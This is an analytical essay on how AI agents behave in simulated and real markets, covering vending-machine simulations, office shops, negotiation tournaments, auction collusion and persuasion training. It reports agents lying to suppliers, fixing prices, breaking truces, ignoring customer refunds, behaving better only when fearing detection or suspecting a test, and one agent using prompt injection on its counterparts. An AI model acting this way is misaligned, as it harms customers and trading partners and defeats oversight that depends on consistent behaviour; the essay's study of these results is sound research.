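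In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it works as an agent, according to its system card, the report that accompanies a new model's release. One example is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Anthropic says its safeguards close the gap in practice. According to a post listed by Backlist, Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, thought the system card's findings explained the vending result, because Opus 4.8 had coped badly with agents that tried to exploit it.

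Honesty and gullibility might still have a common cause, since training that makes a model more cooperative could make it both less willing to lie and more willing to believe its suppliers. If so, making a model more honest this way would also make it worse at business until developers found a way to train honesty without gullibility. But models can be gullible for other reasons. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 also did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much, paying one that had already gone out of business and buying soda at $2.40 a can.

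If honesty cost Opus 4.8 money, it most likely did so in bargaining. A hypothetical agent that buys 5,000 items a year at $1 each instead of 50 cents spends an extra $2,500. Opus 4.7 may have got some of its lower prices through false claims, and some through patience or larger orders. To help separate these causes, researchers could mark the negotiations in Andon's transcripts in which an agent lied, then compare the discounts with those from honest negotiations over similar goods and order sizes.

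Fable 5 went back to lying but still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, so lying was not enough to restore the lost income.

Opus 4.8's better conduct may also have been fragile. Andon had the impression that it declined unethical actions because it feared the consequences. In one case, it decided against colluding because this was "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it considered whether a rival might report it, concluded that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, gave ethical reasons for refusing to collude. An agent that behaves well only when it expects punishment will be aggressive in a market without good enforcement.

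### Opus 5's record and the July Arena

Opus 5 set a single-player record in July with an average balance of $11,182, which includes the initial $500. It had no rivals in those runs, so broken agreements can't have contributed to the record. Press reports often misattributed the record to the model's conduct in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) stated that Opus 5 reached that balance while breaking agreements with rival agents. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) wrongly described $11,182 as the winning profit in a competition with two other models.

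In the Arena, Opus 5 seems to have come second. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Over six games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead is too small to show that keeping agreements increases profits. According to Retail Systems, it also started the deception by persuading its rivals to accept a minimum price and then immediately charging less. The totals of broken agreements also need to be compared with how many agreements each agent made, since an agent that made 40 and broke 11 would be more reliable than one that made two and broke both.

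Nor is it obvious that breaking these truces was bad for everyone else. Many of them were agreements to keep prices up. An agent that promises to charge $3 for water and then charges $2 has deceived its rivals, but its customers get cheaper water. The most faithful members of a cartel can be the ones who do customers the most harm. Counting broken promises therefore measures honesty towards rivals and says little about fairness to customers. (At the German petrol stations, by contrast, the software appears to have kept prices high without any promises.)

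Refunds give a rough idea of how much one kind of misconduct was worth. Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. The difference was about $108 a game, or roughly 1.5 per cent of what either model had at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol treated its customers better and apparently still finished with more money. The comparison is rough because the two agents may have received different numbers of complaints.

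According to Epoch AI, Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year of the single-player version. Opus 5 reached less than a fifth of that, and GPT-6 Astra about a quarter. Models at this level have much more to gain from better purchasing and stock control than from cheating customers out of refunds. This may change as models improve. If every agent in a market already buys well and never runs out of stock, a dishonest saving of 1 or 2 per cent could decide which one earns most.

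Random variation adds to the uncertainty. On Andon's leaderboard, the averages for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, with margins of ±$2,094 and ±$1,181 respectively. That gap is too small to show that Opus 5 is better at the task, whether the margins are standard deviations or standard errors. Five runs are enough to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a weak model, but too few to detect the effect of a few hundred dollars in unpaid refunds.

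### Weak enforcement and no reputation

Misconduct in the Arena had few consequences. The agents could report one another to the site's management, but every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened. In one run, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails because this saved money and effort and there was no clear penalty. It also recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar deals.

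TechRepublic compares this with companies where staff can complain but nobody acts on it. Such companies exist, so the Arena isn't completely unrealistic. But its results apply best to markets where cheating is easy and rarely punished, which is also where Hendrycks and colleagues expect unprincipled businesses to do well. Misconduct that is profitable in such markets may not be profitable elsewhere. If it isn't clearly profitable even in such markets, the pessimistic claim looks weaker, at least for agents of this ability.

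Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to make it do so. Andon speculates that the model avoided misconduct that was easy to detect rather than misconduct that was seriously harmful. If so, the risk of detection may matter even in a simulation. In a real market, audits and lawsuits would find little misconduct by such an agent, while suppliers kept losing money to its small lies.

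Reputation has little effect in the simulation either. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest products, so a customer who never got a refund has no reason to avoid the machine. Each game also ends after a year. A supplier that discovers a lie can't warn the next agent's suppliers, and the pseudonyms prevent other agents from learning to distrust a particular model over several games. A real vending company would want to keep its suppliers and location for longer than a year. Most of the costs that might make dishonesty unprofitable would come after the game ends, so the final balance doesn't include them.

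The models also often suspected that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If the models treat the test as a game, their lies may resemble bluffing in poker, which tells us little about how someone does business. Petersson responds that people reliably know when they are playing a video game, but it is less clear that models can tell a simulation from real work. A model that wrongly concluded that its real customers were simulated might treat them just as badly.

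Suspicion also sometimes made Opus 4.8 more cautious, because the model reasoned about what punishment the designers might have programmed into the simulation. The bias could therefore go in either direction, and it may differ between models. Two models that would behave identically in a real shop could behave differently in the simulation because one was better at recognising a test.

The instruction to do whatever it takes also makes it hard to tell what the models do by default. Many owners would not want their agent to treat a profit target as permission to lie. TechRepublic cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of every model. If vending agents respond in the same way, Andon could run one model under the usual instruction and again with an added rule against deceiving suppliers, customers or rivals.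 Because both groups would have the same ability, the difference in balance would show roughly how much money the rule cost the owner. To detect a difference of $500 with margins like those of Opus 5, Andon would need far more than five runs of each.

A second change would test enforcement by having management investigate some of the reports and fine agents that had lied. If honest models then overtook dishonest ones of similar ability, that would support the view that conduct depends more on a market's rules than on competition itself.

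### Real shops run by Claude

Claude has also run real shops, and its best-known failures there came from being too generous. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Under its instructions, Claude had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

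Claude gave in to its customers rather than cheating them. Anthropic's employees got discount codes and free items by asking in chat messages, and Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent better tools, such as improved web search, and added another agent to act as its chief executive. Anthropic thought the first shop had struggled partly because Claude lacked the tools to run a business properly. That explanation is compatible with the one about helpfulness. An agent without good records of its costs can't easily tell when a discount will lose money, and one that is eager to please may grant the discount even when it can tell.

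A trial at the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 used a similar arrangement, in which one Claude agent ran a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and another acted as chief executive. The business started with $1,000. Journalists persuaded the kiosk agent to give away stock, and it also ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. Futurism reports that such decisions ruined the business.

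The simulated and real agents had similar aims, but Opus 4.6 harmed customers in the simulation to make money for the owner, while Claude lost the owner's money in the newsroom to please customers. Too much else differed between the two settings to conclude that models are ruthless towards simulated people and kind to real ones. Anthropic's first shop used Sonnet 3.7, a much weaker model than Opus 4.6. The human customers were also unusually demanding, since they were employees of an AI company and journalists looking for a story. They could make up new arguments every day, and many of them were trying to outwit the agent for fun.

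The real shops show that an owner can lose money when an agent can't refuse customers' requests. This creates commercial pressure for firmer agents, but a firm agent doesn't have to be dishonest. A shopkeeper can refuse a discount, give the true reason and still refund an expired chocolate bar. A developer could train the model to hold its prices, but would then need to check that the training hadn't also taught it to invent reasons for refusing discounts.

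By August 2025, Andon had installed seven real vending machines at AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that it later opened shops and cafés where AI agents make the decisions and people do the physical work. A lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. To hire a barista for one café, it advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers itself.

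These businesses could provide evidence that the simulation can't. A real supplier can check a claim about a rival's quote, refuse the next order or warn other suppliers, and a customer who doesn't get a refund can buy coffee elsewhere. If Andon recorded every false statement its agents made and followed each supplier and customer for a year or two, it could see which ones people discovered and how much business the agents lost as a result. The agents would also have employees, who would find it much harder than customers to leave after being misled because they depend on the business for their wages.

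## Tournaments and markets of negotiating agents

Unlike an employee who depends on a café for wages, a buyer or supplier can usually refuse an offer they dislike, so an agent that pushes too hard may lose the deal. Researchers have used tournaments and simulated markets to find out how often this happens and whether better terms on the remaining deals make up for the lost ones.

Most of these experiments measure hard bargaining, which is milder than aggression. An agent that asks for a high price and concedes slowly hasn't lied or exceeded its permissions. But hard bargaining and deception both take money from an outsider, and can backfire if the outsider is free to leave.

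### Profit per deal and total profit

Suppose two agents sell identical lamps that cost their owners $60 each, and each agent negotiates with 100 buyers:

| | Tough seller | Moderate seller |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $100 | $90 |
| Profit per deal | $40 | $30 |
| Deals closed | 50 | 70 |
| Total profit | $2,000 | $2,100 |

Total profit is the number of negotiations multiplied by the closing rate and the profit per deal. The tough seller earns a third more on each lamp but slightly less overall. It would earn more in total if it closed more than 52.5 per cent of its negotiations, so a small change in how often buyers walk away can reverse the result.

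The result also depends on whether lamps or buyers are scarce. If each owner had only 40 lamps, there would be enough buyers for both agents to sell out, even if the tough seller lost some. The tough seller would then earn $1,600 and the other $1,200.

### Warmth and dominance in 120,000 negotiations

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so differences in the underlying model can't explain the results. Each agent negotiated with every other agent, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. (A later version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.)

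One scenario was the sale of a chair, where a better price for one side was a worse price for the other. The other two, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues that mattered less to them.

GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertive and competitive tactics. The researchers then estimated

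outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + ε

where β₁ and β₂ show how the outcome changes with one point of each trait while the other stays the same. For the negotiations over several issues, their estimates imply these differences between an agent that scores 0 on a trait and one that scores 100:

| Outcome | Warmth | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negotiations ending in a deal | Rises from about 57% to 73% | No significant change |
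| Agent's points, all negotiations | +259 | +29 (not significant) |
| Agent's points, completed deals only | −61 | +41 |
| Joint value, completed deals only | +1 (not significant) | −11 |
| Counterpart's satisfaction, all negotiations | +0.6 | +0.04 (not significant) |

A completed deal was worth about 1,800 points to an agent, so the warmest agents gave up roughly 3 per cent on each deal. They more than made up for this by closing more deals. In the chair sale, warmth also led to more deals, but neither trait had a significant effect on how much money an agent made.

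The counterparts' satisfaction seems to have depended mostly on whether they got a deal. Among completed negotiations over several issues, an agent's warmth made no significant difference to its counterpart's satisfaction. There was therefore little sign that hard bargaining left the other agent less satisfied if it ended in a deal, though people might resent it.

The most exploitative tactic in the tournament came from an agent called Inject+Voss, which used prompt injection to make its counterparts reveal what they would accept. It then answered any offer worse than that with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. It claimed more value than any other agent but ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for counterparts' satisfaction. The agent's author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation software to large corporations.

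Inject+Voss lost the overall competition because the organisers included satisfaction in the score. Its counterparts could neither warn other agents about it nor refuse to negotiate with it again. An owner who cared only about money from one-off deals would have had good reason to choose Inject+Voss.

The overall winner prepared thoroughly before negotiating and protected its plans from agents like Inject+Voss. It closed 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7 per cent for value claimed and the top 3 per cent for satisfaction. An agent can therefore do well for its owner without leaving the other side unhappy, at least if it prepares better than most of its rivals.

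Warmth is also a poor measure of honesty, since a warm agent and a cold one could both mislead a seller. An agent called Mr. Nice Guy, which scored 95 for warmth, was instructed to seem unconcerned with its own gain, mention that it ran a group of 21,000 people who might want furniture, and then offer $0 for a table. A cold agent called The Art of the Deal was instructed to lie about deadlines and invent facts.

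The participants chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have done better for reasons other than warmth. For example, one agent that scored 0 on both traits had the instructions "Be the worst negotiator possible". A cleaner test would give the same agent the same strategy with and without the friendly language.

### Tough openings that still lead to deals

Hard bargaining doesn't always reduce the share of negotiations that end in a deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues had five frontier models negotiate with one another 15,000 times, as both buyers and sellers. Neither side knew the other's price limit. If a seller will accept as little as $60 and a buyer will pay up to $100, they have a $40 surplus to divide, and a price of $90 gives the seller three-quarters of it.

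The model with the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate opened far above its cost, then conceded enough to reach a deal. The most accommodating buyer got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Perhaps it conceded so early that it had nothing left to offer when a seller held out.

Like most comparisons between models, this one can't separate style from ability. The model that opened aggressively may also have been the best at judging when to concede. Still, the result shows that patience and high opening demands needn't drive a partner away. Bergemann and colleagues also cite research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid less.

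The smaller models that Bergemann and colleagues trained to negotiate faced the same trade-off as the lamp sellers. Imitating recorded negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training by reinforcement learning restored the number of deals but lost some of the extra surplus. The reward was the same whether a model sensibly walked away or accepted a deal at a loss, so the models learned to close deals.

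Hostility seems to be much less useful than firmness. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) told buyer and seller agents to display particular emotions while negotiating over 350 consumer products. They tested five models, most of them old by 2026. Multiplying the deal rate by the average discount gives a rough measure of what a buyer saved per negotiation:

| Buyer's assigned emotion | Deals | Average discount in a deal | Saving per negotiation, as a share of the retail price |
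|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Fearful buyers got the best prices but closed so few deals that they saved much less than happy ones. The deal rates look low partly because half of the buyers had a budget below the seller's cost, so they should never have reached a deal.

The result for angry buyers is somewhat uncertain because their instructions told them to "resist aggressive discount requests", which makes sense for a seller but not for a buyer. However, Luca and colleagues got similar deal rates when they gave the agents only the name of the emotion.

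### One seller with several buyers

A seller with several potential buyers can lose some of them and still make a sale. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one seller offer a product to several buyers with different secret budgets. The buyers couldn't see one another's conversations, and any of them could quit. The seller had too few messages to bargain with everyone at length, so it had to decide whose budget was worth exploring.

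Frontier models did this badly, tending to pursue whoever made the highest early bid rather than look for buyers who could pay more. The researchers attribute this partly to training that rewards politeness and cooperation. They argue that agreeableness turns a model's fluency into "a financial liability", because the model closes many deals but makes unnecessary concessions.

Anthropic had suspected a similar cause when Claude gave too many discounts to customers of the company's office shop. The owner there also needed an agent that was firmer but still honest.

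Liu, Chen and colleagues then trained a seller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the surplus it earned and penalising it for selling below cost or breaking the format. The seller learned to start with high prices and ask questions that revealed which buyers had larger budgets. It earned substantially more than the frontier models and also did well against unfamiliar types of buyer.

In a follow-up, *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller had several similar products, and each buyer wanted at most one. Accepting an early offer could now block a better deal, because it removed both a product and a buyer who might have paid more for something else. The trained seller matched or outperformed models with around a trillion parameters. Learning to match buyers with products can make both sides better off, unlike learning to find a buyer's limit, which mainly moves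 money to the seller.

These rewards do not penalize a seller for misleading a buyer, for example by inventing a rival bid, unless the buyer quits. The higher earnings show that profit-based training can produce firmer bargainers, but researchers would need to count false statements before and after training to learn whether it also makes agents lie more.

### Rival agents that need the same partners

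The results change when an agent's rivals are bargaining with the same partners. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers hire carriers to transport goods. The researchers all have ties to an AI laboratory at a freight technology company. They built nine kinds of negotiating program, ranging from fixed rules to reinforcement learning, and entered all nine as both shippers and carriers.

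Each negotiation worked in three steps:

1. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at the same time, with six turns each.
2. A matching procedure ranked the agreed deals. Shippers preferred the cheapest carriers, and carriers preferred the shippers who paid most.
3. Each agent kept at most one deal. An agent without a match earned nothing.

An agent could therefore agree on a price and still lose the business to a cheaper rival. The researchers ran one balanced market and two in which they removed two of the nine programs from one side. They removed each of the 36 possible pairs in turn, so that no program gained from the absence of a particular opponent.

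One carrier program had learned to bargain only in isolated two-party negotiations. When carriers were scarce, it earned more than all eight rivals. When shippers were scarce, its match rate fell from 62 to 16 per cent. With seven shippers for nine carriers, the average carrier could have matched up to 78 per cent of the time, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the low rate. The program either failed to agree prices or agreed prices that lost to cheaper offers.

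This resembles the lamp example. The same program was the best carrier in one market and nearly useless in another, although its behaviour had not been changed. An owner who tested it only in two-party negotiations would not have seen the problem.

A second program trained against rivals kept its match rate above 91 per cent in every market, but as a shipper it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three markets. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced this to a technical fault that gave the program different inputs in the tournament from those it had trained on. Its poor earnings therefore don't show that accommodating agents lose money.

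The researchers also entered nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading commercial models. They lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One model found a match only 2.5 per cent of the time because it kept exceeding a 90-second limit. A slow agent might lose customers in the same way in a real market, and if it were also polite, its poor sales could be wrongly blamed on its politeness.

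### Sellers that coordinate against buyers

Sellers can weaken buyers' threat to walk away by agreeing not to undercut one another. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, using the now-old models GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80 and five buyers valued it at $100, which put the competitive price at $90. In each of 30 rounds, the auction paired the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set each pair's trade price halfway between the two.

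The Claude sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers, for example by lowering their prices to secure a trade. The GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more with one another:

| Sellers | Average trade price | Total seller profit | 95% confidence interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 | $474 to $746 |
| All Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 | $463 to $613 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude | $89.37 | $638 | $452 to $812 |

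The Claude sellers earned about 11 per cent less than the GPT-4.1 sellers, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to establish that restraint cost them money. The mixed group, where the two models competed for the same buyers, matters most for market selection, but its combined earnings don't show which model earned more.

Other versions of the experiment gave clearer evidence that higher prices can reduce sellers' total profit. Agrawal and colleagues added a message from a chief executive who threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins. The average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26, but total profit fell from $451 to $378. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers made about 23 trades instead of 43. The fall in profit could again be due to chance, but the sellers clearly gave up many trades for better margins.

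Supervision helped only when nobody was pressing the sellers for profit. When Agrawal and colleagues told some sellers that a regulator was reading their messages and could revoke their licences, the average price fell to $86.24. When the sellers also received the executive's threat, the price was $96.16, almost the same as without supervision.

Letting the sellers exchange messages also increased coordination and raised their asking prices, but it didn't clearly increase profit. Buyers could refuse to pay, so this kind of coordination may be more profitable where buyers can't wait, as with drivers whose tanks are empty.

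### Deception and a seller with a bad name

A buyer can reject a high price immediately, but has to notice a lie before rejecting it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets that includes some in which either side may misrepresent the product. In some of these, the seller is also a monopolist or has a damaged reputation, for example because of a scandal.

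The researchers tested three GPT models and two Gemini models, all old by 2026. Averaging their deal rates for a single product gives:

| Market | Average deal rate |
|---|---|
| Plain negotiation | 78.4% |
| Either side may deceive | 78.6% |
| Deception possible, one seller with no competitors | 75.2% |
| Deception possible, seller with a bad name | 68.1% |

The possibility of deception barely changed how often buyers agreed to a deal. A seller's bad reputation lowered the rate for all five models, by about ten percentage points on average. When buyers could choose among several products, a bad reputation lowered the average rate by only four points, and two models closed slightly more deals with the disreputable seller.

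Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing reputation, but the researchers assigned the bad reputation to sellers, who didn't earn it by lying and couldn't lose it by behaving well. AgoraBench also scores only the buyer, by combining its share of the surplus, how far it moved the price and whether it got the product it wanted. Oh and colleagues can therefore show how a bad reputation affected sales, but not whether a lying seller earned more than an honest one.

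Buyers' agents may also fail to use the choices they have. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market from Microsoft, tests whether sellers can sway buyers' agents with psychological persuasion, fake credentials or prompt injection, and whether the agents favour offers because of their position in search results or order of arrival.

Either weakness would change what competition rewards. If an agent took the first acceptable offer, an honest seller with a better product could lose to one that replied faster. If the agent believed false credentials, a choice of twenty sellers would do little to protect its owner. The number of available partners is therefore a poor measure of how well a market punishes bad conduct.

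### Real goods and real colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the only one of these experiments in which people had to hand over their belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week without human intervention. In the market whose trades were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

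Some participants asked for tough tactics, and one told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Anthropic compared the results across this market and three parallel ones:

| Outcome | Effect of aggressive instructions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Seller's price, adjusted for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
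| Price a buyer paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item before the adjustment, but they had wanted about $26 more to begin with.

Anthropic concluded that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced the smaller Haiku 4.5, sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and buyers paid $2.45 less. But the p-value for aggressive buyers implies that their effect on the price could be anywhere from about $3 less to about $4.50 more. That range includes a saving as large as the $2.45 from the better model, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain from hard bargaining.

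Anthropic assigned the models at random in two of the markets, but participants chose their own instructions. People who asked for tough tactics may have owned different things or had less realistic expectations. Participants were also trading with colleagues in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive.

Most people with weaker agents didn't notice. Participants rated deals made by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. An owner who can't tell that an agent is losing money is unlikely to replace it, which weakens selection for any trait that raises profits by a few dollars, including aggression.

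### When toughness pays and when restraint pays

The experiments differ in whether agents meet again, what they know about one another and how they find a partner:

| Experiment | Repeated dealing? | Past conduct visible? | Choice of partner | What paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | No | No | Assigned, but free to walk away | Warmth overall, dominance within a deal |
| Bergemann and colleagues | No | No | Assigned, but free to walk away | High openings followed by concessions |
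| *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* | No | No | Seller chose whom to pursue | Firmness and searching for richer buyers |
| de Avila-Armenta and colleagues | No lasting relationships | No | Best price won | Depended on which side was scarce |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 30 rounds | Market outcomes only | Best price won | Higher prices, without clearly higher profit |
| Oh and colleagues | No | Only as an assigned bad name | Assigned, but free to walk away | A good name, judging by deal rates |
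| Anthropic | One week, among colleagues | Colleagues may have known one another | Free | No clear effect of toughness |

Tough bargaining works best when the other side has few alternatives, or when the agent has so many that losing one deal matters little. It works less well when rivals offer the same thing and each lost deal means lost income. Even then, an agent that opens with a high demand can do well if it concedes at the right time.

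The freedom to walk away is enough to limit high prices, because buyers see them immediately, but it is not enough to limit deception. A successful lie makes a bad offer look good, so the victim has no reason to walk away until later. Free choice of partner can even reward lying, since an agent that falsely claims to have a better product will attract buyers from an honest competitor. A market can punish lies only if people discover them and remember who told them.

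Repeated dealing could make that memory valuable. Suppose the tough lamp seller closes 55 deals instead of 50, earning $2,200 to the moderate seller's $2,100. If 20 of its customers and 50 of the moderate seller's then return to buy another lamp at the same price, the moderate seller moves ahead, with a total profit of $3,600 to the tough seller's $3,000. An owner who counted only first sales would miss this advantage.

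Little research has tested whether agents would behave like these customers. Vaccaro and colleagues leave repeated dealings between agents with memories to future research. Two-party experiments may also be a poor guide to larger markets. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) scored recent models on how well they found deals that benefit both sides. The models' average score fell by 5.7 points out of 100 as the number of participants grew.

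A useful experiment would have buyers choose among several sellers with similar products and prices, and would show them each seller's verified record of false statements in only half of the markets. If lying sellers earned more than honest ones only where the record was hidden, the visible record would explain the difference. The experiment could also let owners relaunch a discredited agent under a new name. Real owners can do this easily, so a bad record would restrain them only if it stayed attached to the owner as well as the agent.

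## Experiments in which success decides what the next agents learn

Nobody used the results of the negotiation tournaments to build the next agents. Sales records can show which product won, but rarely what its developer learned from winning. A few research groups have run experiments in which success shapes the next agents, either by training a model on winning messages or by copying successful agents and removing unsuccessful ones. This sometimes made deception more common in the next agents, though often only slightly. In several of the copying experiments, cooperative agents spread faster than aggressive ones.

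### Training models on messages that win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

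Each audience had 20 members, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Every member had a short biography from a dataset of characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For the sales task, the basic training method, rejection fine-tuning, worked like this:

1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product, with some reasoning before each.
2. The 20 customers compared the pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose which product to buy.
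3. The researchers kept the pitch that most customers chose, along with its reasoning, and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model to make the winning text more likely.

The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the customers had thought. In simplified form, both methods adjust the model to reduce

L = −log P(winning pitch | product) − λ Σᵢ log P(thoughts of customer i | product, both pitches)

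where P is the probability that the model gives to a text. Rejection fine-tuning sets λ to 0 and text feedback sets it to 1. The extra term tells the model why a pitch won as well as that it won.

Neither method involves telling the model to lie. With rejection fine-tuning, a false claim enters the training data only if the model happens to write one and the pitch containing it wins. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o on users' preferences was similar in principle, but used real people and many other signals.

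El and Zou trained on 1,024 products and tested on 1,024 others, with equally large sets of candidates and articles. The trained and untrained models competed for the same audience, and GPT-4o checked their messages for misconduct. This table shows how far each trained model's win rate rose above 50 per cent, in percentage points:

| Task | Model | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
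| Sales | Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 |
| Sales | Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 |
| Elections | Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 |
| Elections | Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 |
| Social media | Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 |
| Social media | Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 |

The next table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change in brackets:

| Misconduct | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
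|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
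| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

El and Zou report that misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both training methods.

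### How large the increases were

The relative figures sound much worse than the absolute ones. Qwen's 57 per cent increase in misrepresentation means that about 15 of 1,024 pitches were misleading, up from about nine. If we treat each message as an independent draw, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. By the same rough calculation, the only increases clearly too large for chance are the two in Qwen's disinformation on social media. El and Zou report margins of error, but these measure only how much GPT-4o's verdicts varied across three checks of the messages. They also seem to have trained each model only once per condition, so a second training run might have given different results.

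The increases are more convincing as a group. For example, disinformation in campaign speeches rose by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in all four cases.

Some labels are broader or narrower than they sound. "Disinformation" means any figure that was not in the source material, so the test would flag a correct total that the source did not state but miss a lie that contained no numbers. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. "Populism" means charged phrases such as "take back", which an honest candidate might use. Of these labels, misrepresentation in sales is the closest to aggression towards outsiders. In El and Zou's example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

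The paper's abstract also pairs some gains with the wrong costs. It sets a 6.3 per cent increase in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback:

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Increases in misconduct in the abstract | Increases that belong with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
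| Sales | 6.3% (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% (Llama, text feedback) | 5.7% |
| Elections | 4.9% (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation 22.3%, populism 12.5% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | Disinformation 26.2%, populism 8.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation 188.6%, unsafe acts 16.3% (Qwen, text feedback) | The same |

With the correct pairing, the sales result looks milder and the election disinformation looks slightly worse. "Increase in sales" is also misleading, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not grow. Customers chose the trained model's product 56.3 per cent of the time.

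### Did the deception win customers?

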